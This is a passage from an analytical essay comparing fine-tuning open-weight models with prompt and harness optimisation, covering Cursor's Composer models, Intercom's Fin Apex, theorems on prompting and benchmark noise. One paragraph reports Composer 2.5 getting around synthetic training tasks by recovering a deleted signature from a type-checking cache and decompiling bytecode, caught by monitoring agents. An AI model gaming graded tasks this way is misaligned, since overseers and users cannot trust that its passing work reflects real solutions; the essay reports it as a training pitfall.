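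Cursor also trained Composer to manage its own memory. When a conversation outgrows the context window, a harness usually has a model replace it with a summary, a step known as compaction. During training, one attempt could include several summaries, and the final reward applied to them as well as to the code. Summaries that dropped something important tended to precede failures, so training made such summaries less likely. Cursor reports that this method consistently produced fewer errors than separate prompt-based compaction and used far fewer tokens. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that compressing the history in a set-up without such training lowered ProgramBench scores.

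Cursor tracked both the average score and the best of several attempts on held-out tasks during reinforcement learning, and both rose throughout training. The model had learned to solve some problems that it used to miss even with several attempts. If training had only made the model more likely to pick solutions it could already find, a harness could have gotten much the same benefit by sampling many attempts and checking them.

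### What the training added

Cursor ran the untrained Kimi K2.5 in its own harness, so the report shows what training added while the harness stayed the same. Moonshot also published scores for Kimi K2.5 on two of the tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's harness | Composer 2 in Cursor's harness | Gain in points | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | 61.3% | 25.3 | none |
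| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 8.6 | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 61.7% | 14.4 | 50.8% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Kimi K2.5 without Cursor's training did almost as well in Moonshot's tests as Composer 2 did in Cursor's. Most of the 8.6-point gain from training may therefore have come from fixing a poor fit between Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's harness, which a builder could also fix by changing the harness. On Terminal-Bench, however, Composer 2 scored about 11 points higher than Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5.

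In the notation used earlier, the gains in the table are J(θ′, π, C) − J(θ, π, C), with Cursor's own π and C. A builder deciding whether to train would want to know how far J(θ′, π, C) exceeds the best score the untrained weights could reach with any prompt and harness. Cursor's report doesn't make this comparison, but a search like Meta-Harness, run on Kimi K2.5 for CursorBench tasks, would have supplied it. I doubt the search would have closed a 25-point gap, but it could have narrowed it.

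CursorBench results also call for some caution, because the benchmark is private, Cursor both runs it and sells the model being tested, and Cursor designed the training to resemble the same kind of work. There are still good reasons to prefer it to public tests. Cursor built it from its own engineers' coding sessions, the requests are short and vague, and the reference solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on the SWE-bench tests.

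Composer 2 did not overtake the best closed model even on CursorBench, where GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% in Cursor's harness and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%. GPT-5.4 also led on the other two tests. Still, training had brought Composer 2 from far behind the leaders to about their level, at a lower running cost.

Critics objected that Cursor had not made the origin of its model clear. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, replied by congratulating Cursor and saying that it used Kimi K2.5 under an authorised commercial partnership, with Fireworks AI hosting the model for training and use (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

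### Composer 2.5 and the move to Grok

Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new training method that targets individual mistakes. When an attempt runs to several hundred thousand tokens, a single reward gives little information about which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and goes on to solve the task, the mistake hardly changes the final reward.

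To correct a faulty step, Cursor inserts a short hint just before it, such as a reminder of the available tools. Let c be the conversation up to that step, h the hint and y the model's next message. For that turn only, training moves $p_\theta(y \mid c)$, the model's distribution without the hint, towards $p_\theta(y \mid c, h)$, its distribution with the hint, so the model learns to behave as if it had read the hint. This stores the effect of a prompt in the weights, but it has the same limit as a prompt, because the hint has to produce the right behaviour for training to copy it.

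Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and the model has to rebuild it until the tests pass. The model found ways around some of these tasks. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache, and on another task it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught these workarounds with monitoring agents, but a company that trains on automatically graded tasks has to budget for similar monitoring.

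Cursor's *Composer* reports that Composer 2.5 scored higher than Composer 2 on a harder version of CursorBench (63.2% versus 52.2%), SWE-bench Multilingual (79.8% versus 73.7%) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (69.3% versus 61.7%). Both models have the same base, so training probably accounts for most of the improvement, although the harness may also have improved between March and May. Cursor says that its own training used 85% of the computation behind the model, and Moonshot's used the rest.

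*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports independent results for Composer 2.5 from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On a combined index of three coding tests, Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line tool, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, both at very high reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 beat both models when they ran in Cursor's tool, and it cost about a tenth as much per task as Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. A trained open-weight model therefore came close to the best closed agents. However, the comparison leaves out Kimi K2.5 without Cursor's training, so estimates of the training gain still depend on Cursor's own figures.

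Cursor has since put its main effort into Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, and released in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling it "an Opus-class model". According to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!*, the two companies started with a newly pretrained model and continued training it on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. They also used a broader training mix than Composer's. Cursor left out the model's CursorBench score because an old copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally been included in the training data, which gave the model an advantage on that benchmark, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

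SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor (2026) on 14 August. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a later model built on a still larger base. The model scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, between GPT-5.6 Sol (41.7%) and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (51.8%). Composer 2.5 stayed on sale, and Cursor promised more models of the same size as Composer 2.5.

Cursor, the company that best shows what a firm can do with someone else's open weights, has thus moved to training from scratch on a partner's computers, which very few others could do. Its older weights did not last long either. It retired Composer 1 on 16 March 2026, according to an email a customer posted in *Clarification on Composer 1 retirement (March 16 migration email)*. The tasks, graders, usage data and working copy of the product that Cursor used for training did carry over from one model to the next.

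### Intercom's Fin Apex

In March 2026, Intercom replaced the main model inside Fin, the AI agent it sells for answering customers' questions, with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. Intercom trained an open-weight base by reinforcement learning on records of which conversations ended with the customer's problem solved. The company declined to name the base, telling VentureBeat only that it has hundreds of billions of weights.

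Apex resolved 73.1% of customer issues without human help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 69.6%. Intercom supplied these figures to VentureBeat, which leaves open whether they would hold up outside such a narrow task. Neither VentureBeat's article nor Intercom's announcement gives a sample size. At these rates, each model would have to handle about 3,900 conversations to distinguish a two-point gap from chance. Intercom could easily have run a test that large, since Fin handles over two million conversations a week. At that volume, two points would mean about 40,000 more resolved issues a week. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the model directly, because Intercom offers Apex only inside Fin.

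Intercom also reports that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. But the main model that Apex replaced in Fin was Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than any of the closed models in the comparison. Switching to GPT-5.4 might have produced part of that increase.

Fin's history complicates the argument. Fin resolved 23% of issues when it launched and averaged 67% by the time of the announcement. Most of that 44-point rise happened before Apex, while Fin's main answering model still came from a large laboratory. Better closed models, Intercom's own engineering and some smaller models that it began to train in 2025 probably all contributed. Apex resolved two percentage points more issues than the best closed alternative, but its speed and cost may matter more to Intercom. It answers 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest competitor and costs about a fifth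 as much as using frontier models directly.

### Data, staff and the next closed model

Both companies had unusual resources. Intercom's AI group grew from about 6 researchers to 60 in three years, and the company regards its billions of records of customer conversations as the resource others can't copy. Cursor trained Composer 2 on computers in several regions of the world.

A small training effort can produce very little. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3 8B on 5,543 recorded attempts at 183 programming tasks, made in four public harnesses. In one version they judged each attempt against others in the same harness, and in another against attempts in all four. If every attempt at a task succeeds in one harness and fails in another, the model learns nothing from the same-harness comparison, while the pooled comparison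 rewards whatever the successful attempts did.

Neither helped much, with average gains on SWE-bench Verified of 0.48 and 0.77 points over a version trained only on examples, and even the larger gain could be chance. The choice of harness mattered far more, with average scores ranging from 2.1% to 9.3%. The model solved few tasks, so it had few successes to learn from, and it learnt mostly from old attempts rather than new ones. HarnessAdapt-RL achieved much larger gains with a model of similar size, which suggests that the training method was at least part of the problem.

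A trained model also has to compete with whatever the large laboratories release next. When Cursor compared Composer 2.5 with GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5's published score of 82.7% was more than 13 points higher. VentureBeat describes Intercom's two-point lead as wider than the usual gap between successive generations of frontier models. If so, the lead may not last long, because OpenAI has released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 since. Intercom's answer is to retrain on newer bases as they appear, which depends on open-weight models staying reasonably close to closed ones, as Intercom thinks they will.

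### Changing the harness after training

A model trained in one harness may do worse in another. *ClawsBench* (2026) compared four models in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenClaw, a harness that works with many models. The models completed between 2 and 29 percentage points more tasks in their developers' harnesses, and the largest gap was for GPT-5.4 in Codex. The gap shrank to 6 points or less when the researchers gave both harnesses written skills and general instructions. Most of the 29 points had therefore come from missing instructions, which a builder can supply without changing the weights. This makes the original gap weaker evidence than it seems that developers fit models to their harnesses.

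In other comparisons, too, models gained little or no consistent advantage from their developer's own harness. In Ursekar and colleagues' experiment, where strong models improved the harnesses of weaker ones, the strong models did better in their developer's own harness than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in mini-swe-agent in only 6 of 20. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that OpenCode trailed other harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

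These studies use finished commercial models, whose training nobody outside the developers can inspect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained models themselves on ALFWorld, the text game about household chores, and found that a harness added only after training recovered little of the benefit of training with it. They also changed the definitions of the tools after training. Kim, Choi and colleagues report these success rates for one Qwen model in two harnesses, which they label mid and high:

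| Tool definitions | Mid, untrained | Mid, trained | High, untrained | High, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 16.1% | 76.2% | 29.0% | 77.9% |
| Slightly changed | 30.3% | 78.2% | 26.3% | 74.8% |
| Greatly changed | 26.6% | 63.6% | 35.8% | 53.0% |

A small change to the tools did little harm, but a large one lowered the trained model's score by 13 points in one harness and 25 in the other, though it still scored well above the untrained model in both. A company that trains on its own product therefore has to keep its tools fairly stable or pay to retrain the model. Cursor and Intercom can manage this because they own both the model and the harness and sell them together. A company whose customers run the model in their own harnesses can't control the tools.

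## Can a prompt supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks?

The case for prompts assumes that a good enough prompt can make a model with fixed weights do anything, so a builder loses little by having no access to the weights. The case for training assumes that prompts only bring out what training has already put there, so a builder who needs more has to train. Theorists have proved results that seem to support each assumption.

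### What the theorems prove

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that text can get a suitable transformer to carry out any computation a computer can. They constructed one transformer Γ of fixed size. For every computable function φ there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ such that, for every suitably encoded input x,

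$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot x)\big) = \varphi(x).$$

Here "generate" stands for everything Γ writes, and "readout" is a simple program that picks out the answer. The same prompt has to work for infinitely many inputs, so it can't be a list of answers.

The prompt is a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s, written in instructions such as "move left on tape A" or "if this cell holds a 1, jump to instruction 7". Γ writes out the machine's steps one by one and looks back over them to work out what is on the tapes. It needs this record because a transformer that must answer at once can't even tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even in strings of every length.

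Qiu and colleagues designed Γ's weights to follow such programs and assumed exact arithmetic. GPT-6's weights come from training on text, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to execute a long program without error. The builder also has to know the program already, and a harness that runs code would execute it more reliably.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, dispense with special weights altogether. They use soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. With the right soft prompt, even a one-layer transformer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones. The soft prompt encodes n sample points $x_i$ with their values $y_i$, and attention averages the values, giving the most weight to the points nearest the query x:

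$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}},$$

where h sets how far away a point can be and still count. All the knowledge about the function is in the prompt, and the network only looks it up. This gets expensive. For a typical smooth function of ten variables, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many points. Customers who can send only text can't use soft prompts anyway.

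The best-known result on the other side concerns prefix-tuning, which puts learned numbers in front of the input at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, so whatever a prefix can't do, text can't do either. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed what happens inside one attention layer. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of attention that position i gives to token j, and $a_i$ the share that the prefix takes. With the prefix in place, the share becomes

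$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(1 - a_i).$$

If a position divided its attention 60/30/10 among three tokens and the prefix takes half of the attention, the new shares are 30, 15 and 5 percent. The first token still gets twice as much as the second, whatever the prefix contains. The prefix also pushes the layer's output in a direction that doesn't depend on the input. Fine-tuning can change the proportions between the tokens.

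They tested this on very small transformers. One had learnt to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. It reached 85% accuracy on descending order after full fine-tuning, but 0% with a prefix. A second model had learnt four tasks (sorting into ascending order, sorting into descending order, adding one and adding two), and a prefix could make it do any one of them at least 90% of the time. A deeper model trained on the same four tasks was then tested on two new ones. With a prefix, it scored 93% on sorting into ascending order and adding one, which combines two skills it had. It scored 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which needs a skill it had never learnt.

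The formula holds exactly for a single layer. In a deeper network, the prefix's effect on one layer changes the attention in the next, though in a more restricted way than fine-tuning can. Commercial models are trained on many more than four tasks, so more new tasks may be combinations of old ones. They can also write out intermediate steps. For example, a model that could sort in ascending order and reverse a list could sort in descending order in two steps.

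*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simpler example. A network has learnt to predict the tosses of coins whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. In the new task, that probability is always either 0.2 or 0.9. After seven heads in ten tosses, the network estimates a probability of around 0.7, and no opening run of tosses can make it predict as if only those two values were possible. Soft prompts improved its predictions but couldn't make them optimal. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the network updates its predictions.

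In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove several limits on prompts made of ordinary text, one of them by counting. With a vocabulary of T tokens, there are at most $(T+1)^m$ prompts of up to m tokens, but $T^L$ possible answers of L tokens. A prompt can make at most one answer more likely than not, so if m is well below L, most answers have no prompt of that length that reliably produces them. Nearly all of those answers are random strings that nobody wants, so the result matters less to a customer than it may seem.

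Yu and colleagues prove that past some length, a prompt outweighs the question so heavily that the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. This threshold depends on the model's weights, so the theorem gives no usable number for a closed model. They also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They see no conflict with Qiu and colleagues' result, which was for a purpose-built transformer.

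They also calculate how many examples would guarantee that a prompt's score carries over to new cases. To keep the gap below ε with probability 1 − δ, for every prompt of up to L tokens, it is enough to have

$$N \ge \frac{\big(\sqrt{8L\ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5\ln(1/\delta)}\big)^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a 1,000-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000, a gap of ten points and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 9.3 million examples. GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites prompts based on failed attempts, used 450 for HotpotQA. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice because the guarantee covers every possible 1,000-token string, while GEPA compares a few dozen sensible prompts.

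What text can do for a particular commercial model therefore has to be measured.

### Four optimisers on reasoning models

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, measured it on current reasoning models, mainly Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash, with some runs on GPT-6. They compared four families of prompt optimiser:

- Genome search treats a prompt as a form with fixed fields (role, constraints, reasoning instructions, worked examples, output format, final checks) and tries different entries in each.
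- Profile-guided mutation searches the same form but favours the fields that a profile of the model marks as promising.
- GEPA rewrites the whole text freely.
- ESPO has a model diagnose failures and propose rewrites, then selects among them by scoring them on repeated resamples of the examples.

Three of the eight tasks were business-style exercises in financial analysis, contract extraction and mathematics. The other five were public tests: GSM8K, the hardest level of MATH, 60 AIME problems, GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which experts wrote to be very hard.

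Yang and Li scored each optimised prompt and the starting prompt on the same day, because a model's scores drift even with its randomness setting at zero, and that drift could be mistaken for a gain or loss from the new prompt. Repeated scores for one prompt differed by up to 0.7 points within a day and 2.8 points between days. One unchanged GPQA prompt scored 87.3 and, two days later, 65.0. They traced that drop to a change in the provider's service and excluded the bad run.

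They also ran genome search from two starting points. One was the plain prompt, and the other was the same prompt after a set of rules had adjusted it to the model's profile. These are the average scores for qwen3.8-flash, out of 100:

| Task | Plain prompt | Hand-written prompt | Search from plain prompt | Search from adjusted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 66.7 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 30.9 |
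| Contract extraction | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 70.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 77.7 |

Searching from the plain prompt gained nothing, and searching from the adjusted prompt made results worse, with scores ending near 13 in three runs on financial analysis. GEPA gained 0.24 points on financial analysis, which is within the noise, and Yang and Li report no real gain from ESPO either. On AIME, the model already solved all 60 problems. Genome search gained 0.9 to 2.9 points in a simulator that Yang and Li built, but those gains didn't carry over to the real model.

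These results are weaker evidence against prompt search than they look. By default, Yang and Li used 5 examples to develop prompts, 8 to choose between them and 20 held-out examples for the final score. Their search budget was eight rollouts, while GEPA's original experiments averaged nearly 4,000. A prompt that corrected 5% of answers and spoiled none would show no change on 20 questions about 36% of the time. The model's score of 66.7 on financial analysis also left plenty of room for improvement. On GPT-6, GEPA gained about 14 points on that task, though part of the gain came from learning the scorer's rules.

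Their advice to compare every new prompt with the old one on the same day holds up better. They also built an automatic rule for choosing which prompt to deploy, and it picked the best option in 5 of 7 cases. In a larger trial, the rule won 37 of 77 comparisons, while choosing the prompt with the best validation score won 47.

### Three kinds of headroom

Yang and Li explain their results by dividing headroom, the performance a system loses, into three kinds. Knowledge headroom comes from facts or abilities the model lacks, physical headroom from truncated input or output, and protocol headroom from mistakes in format or in following instructions. They argue that prompt optimisation can recover only protocol headroom.

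One test of physical headroom capped the output at 150 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. The score fell to 15, and all six methods of choosing a prompt ended at the bottom of the scale. The model reasoned before it answered, so it probably ran out of tokens before answering. A customer could fix this by raising the cap. A document too long for the context window is a harder problem, but a harness can help by splitting the job.

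The test of knowledge headroom used 90 questions from Humanity's Last Exam that the model answered correctly about 10% of the time. On the 30 held-out questions, each of the six methods got two or three right. GEPA had written chemistry and physics advice into its prompt, including conventions for SMILES, a way of writing molecules as text, but the advice didn't help on the held-out questions. A further round with 100 questions found no significant difference between GEPA's prompt and the plain one (p = 0.219).

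The second knowledge test used 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond. Five methods scored between 85.3 and 86.8. GEPA tried 28 rewrites and accepted none, so it ended with its starting prompt, which scored 87.3 in one run and 88.6 in another. With 190 questions, a small test set is a much less likely explanation for this result.

But Yang and Li didn't check that missing knowledge was the cause. They could have put the relevant facts into the prompt and scored the model again. A much higher score would have shown that the model lacked those facts. Otherwise, the model may have lacked the ability to use them, or some of the test's answers may be wrong. Without that check, "knowledge headroom" largely means whatever the optimisers failed to fix.

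The paper includes no separate experiment on protocol headroom with a real model. The best evidence for protocol headroom is GEPA's gain on GPT-6, some of which came from clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. A DeepSeek model also did better on MATH-500, partly because it wrote answers in the required form.

Whether a better prompt can raise a test score without adding knowledge also depends on the model and the starting prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, started Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond with little more than an instruction to answer the multiple-choice question. Asking a model to improve that prompt, without showing it any questions or answers, raised the score significantly. The rewritten prompt can't have added much science, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have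 been losing marks for some reason other than a lack of scientific knowledge.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A builder can put a missing fact into the prompt, by hand or through retrieval, and a model may use it better there than it would after fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information in the prompt and through fine-tuning. They used invented people and nonsense words so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

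One set of 3,600 examples described fictional celebrities. Some examples put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the whole set in the prompt, the model answered nearly all of these questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the same examples, it answered almost none correctly, because it always picked a name it had seen in the answer position during training.

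The gap was smaller on a richer dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects with real relations between them but nonsense names. The model read 2,200 short articles and then had to reverse facts, combine them, or reason about a category knowing only its parent category. Learning from the prompt worked better than fine-tuning overall, but it helped very little with the last kind of question. On their largest datasets, Lampinen and colleagues gave the model only an eighth of the articles at a time, because performance fell as the context grew. The model still did better than the fine-tuned one.

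Lampinen and colleagues then combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the material in a model's prompt, had the model write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The tuned model matched or beat the prompted one on many of the tests.

A customer with only API access is therefore at no clear disadvantage when the facts fit into a prompt, apart from paying for the extra tokens. With a larger collection, retrieval has to pick the right passages, because the model can't draw conclusions from passages it never receives. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also a small model from 2024, and newer models may handle long contexts better.

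### Skills and many examples

A skill is harder to write down. Lampinen and colleagues ran a preliminary test with "derivatoids", an invented procedure that transforms math-like expressions much as taking a derivative does. The model saw some combinations of the rules and had to apply others. Putting examples in the prompt again worked better than fine-tuning on them, especially when there were few. Adding model-written inferences to the training data narrowed the gap.

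A model that can take derivatives already has most of the parts of this skill, so the result is more like the 93% that Petrov and colleagues got by combining two learnt tasks than the 1% they got on counting. It shows that a prompt can teach a new procedure built from familiar steps.

Lampinen and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which putting hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt improved results on difficult tests. Including every past example also helped in Lee and colleagues' classification experiment. But classification examples like these may mostly show a model how a particular dataset uses its labels, which is closer to supplying facts than to teaching a skill.

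On two harder tasks, AIME math problems and translation from Kalamang, prompts achieved only part of the gain from reinforcement learning. Both experiments used small models, however. A larger model might have more skills for a prompt to bring out and fewer gaps for training to fill.

A fairer test would use a procedure unlike anything in the training data and compare a strong model given hundreds of worked cases in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those cases. Outsiders can't fine-tune the strongest closed models, so they would have to run the test on open-weight ones.

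### How a false instruction can raise scores

A model can score higher after prompt optimisation without having learnt anything true about the task. Melcer and colleagues investigated TextGrad and similar methods, which use written criticisms to revise a prompt. Some researchers compare these criticisms to gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust each weight during training. If the comparison held, wrong criticisms should make the prompt worse.

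Melcer and colleagues tested this by giving the prompt optimiser wrong answers labelled as correct. On GPQA they marked the option after the correct one, on logic puzzles they used random answers, and on arithmetic they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores didn't fall significantly on any of the three. The experiments with 30 runs per setting had a good chance of detecting a large drop, but others had only five runs and could easily have missed one.

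Melcer and colleagues think that the optimiser mostly learns general advice, such as reasoning in steps or answering briefly enough to stay within a length limit. A model can produce such advice from almost any failure, including an imaginary one. The prompts also didn't overfit. After ten passes over 30 training questions, the training score was about the same as after the first. When the training answers were consistently false, the prompts never led the model to reproduce them, whereas fine-tuning would have memorised a set that small.

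One successful prompt contained a false claim. It was for Web of Lies, puzzles in which characters accuse each other of lying and the solver has to work out who is telling the truth. Sometimes the clues don't show whether a character is lying, and the right answer is "unknown", but the prompt said that the puzzles are "ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section with this claim accounted for its success.

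They traced it to a batch in which the model had answered "unknown" to everything. The critic in this run was another model that couldn't see the correct answers. Its feedback on one puzzle was that all three characters were truthful, although one character's status couldn't be determined. The next step turned this mistake into a general rule that "unknown" means giving up too early, which went into the prompt.

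A hypothetical example shows why this works. Out of 100 puzzles, 10 have the answer "unknown". The model answers "unknown" to those 10 and to 30 others that it could have solved. A rule against "unknown" loses the 10 but makes the model try the other 30. If it solves 20 of them, the score rises by 10 points. Criticism based on the real answers led to more accurate but milder advice, such as trying several approaches before answering "unknown". The model often ignored that advice and gave up early, so it scored lower.

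The false rule helps only when "unknown" is rarely correct. If 30 of a customer's 100 cases were undecidable, the rule would do more harm than good, because the system would give a confident answer to all 30. The prompt made the model keep working, which it could already do, but didn't make it better at logic.

### Which edits go with which tasks

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined the individual edits that prompt optimisers make, using logs covering three tools (DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA), five models and eleven tests. For each edit, they recorded the change in accuracy from the previous version of the prompt. The main analysis covers 2,095 edits from DSPy, with a rougher check on 17,708 edits from the other two tools.

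Comparing edits directly would mislead, because optimisers choose them for a reason. They may add warnings mainly to prompts that are already doing badly, for instance. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each prompt was to receive a given kind of edit, based on its length, its number of examples, its room for improvement and similar facts. They then took the edits of that kind (the set E) and all the others (the set O), and compared the weighted average change in accuracy in the two sets:

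$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\sum_{i\in E} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i\in E} w_i} - \frac{\sum_{i\in O} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i\in O} w_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the change in accuracy after edit i. The weight $w_i$ is larger for cases that the estimate made unlikely. If optimisers mostly add warnings to long prompts, a warning added to a short one counts for more. Four associations remained significant after a correction for the large number of comparisons:

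| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential steps | −6.0 |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential steps | +6.2 |
| New rules such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

Gong and Wen suggest that requests for brevity cut short the reasoning that logic problems need. This fits Ariel and colleagues' findings on models that write out their reasoning unless something stops them. The gain from self-monitoring also resembles the Web of Lies case, where the useful part of the prompt pushed the model to keep going.

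The mathematics result is less secure. Most of it comes from one easy test, MultiArith, where accuracy fell by 27.7 points with such rules, compared with 1.9 on GSM8K. Average starting accuracy on the two tests was 97%, so an edit could lower the score far more than raise it. Across all the tasks, Gong and Wen found only a weak link between how much room a task had for improvement and how much it gained, but that doesn't rule out a ceiling effect in this group. They are also inconsistent about whether the sequential group contains one test or two.

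Optimisers usually change several things at once, and the weighting can't correct for unrecorded factors, such as how earlier attempts had failed. Gong and Wen therefore present the figures as associations and don't claim that the edits caused the changes. Adding the same edit to randomly chosen prompts and comparing them with the rest would test whether the edit causes the change, and would need only API access.

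## How much of a reported gain is real?

Many reported gains are only a few points on a benchmark, and a gain of that size can be misleading for four reasons. The higher score may be due to chance. The baseline may have been so weak that any sensible change would have beaten it. The new prompt or harness may be overfitted to the examples its developers used. Or it may exploit the scoring method without doing the task any better.

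### Running the same system twice

Most comparisons run each combination of model and harness once, so they can't separate the harness's effect from luck. Liu and Han added reruns of the same model on the same tasks in the same harness. They tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. The tasks were bugs from SWE-bench Verified, split into the 45 hardest and 447 others.

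On the 45 hardest bugs, each of the three harnesses scored highest with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the remaining model. The harnesses' averages over all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other. Four of the models also attempted the larger set, which allowed twelve comparisons, each between two harnesses running the same model. In eight of these, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

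Liu and Han also counted how many of the hardest bugs went from solved to unsolved, or back, between two runs:

| What changed between the runs | Bugs with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

No harness was reliably better on particular bugs, either. With the two Qwen models, there were twelve cases in which two harnesses got different results on the same bug in both rounds. The same harness did better both times in five of those cases, and the better harness changed between rounds in the other seven.

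A single run can still mislead, even when its result is statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Other reruns vary as much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% on 15 tasks from the retail section of *τ*-bench, which simulates customers with shop orders, and then 86.7% in an identical rerun, a difference of two tasks. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4 points across ten evaluations of one unchanged harness on the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3.

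### How many tasks a comparison needs

When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks on which their results differ can favour either one. If b tasks differ and all of them favour the same system, the probability of such a one-sided result by luck is

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b},$$

which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. By the usual 5% standard, a comparison needs at least six such tasks. Two runs on the 45 hardest bugs typically differ on about six, so all six would have to point the same way. Liu and Han calculate that a set of this size would reveal a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 bugs, a comparison would reveal a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

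A standard approximation covers other cases. Let d be the share of tasks on which the two runs differ and δ the true difference in score. To detect δ four times in five takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\big(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\big)^2}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. With d at 14%, roughly the rate Liu and Han found when they swapped harnesses, a 10-point difference takes about 110 tasks, a 5-point difference about 440 and a 2-point difference about 2,700. The real requirement is slightly higher, because the formula is a little optimistic. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so one run of each system can't confirm a gain of two or three points there.

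### When the harness does matter

Some of the differences Liu and Han found were too large to be due to chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate on the larger set of bugs was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than that of the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. This ended 34 OpenCode attempts, 33 of which failed. Raising the limit for the affected bugs increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

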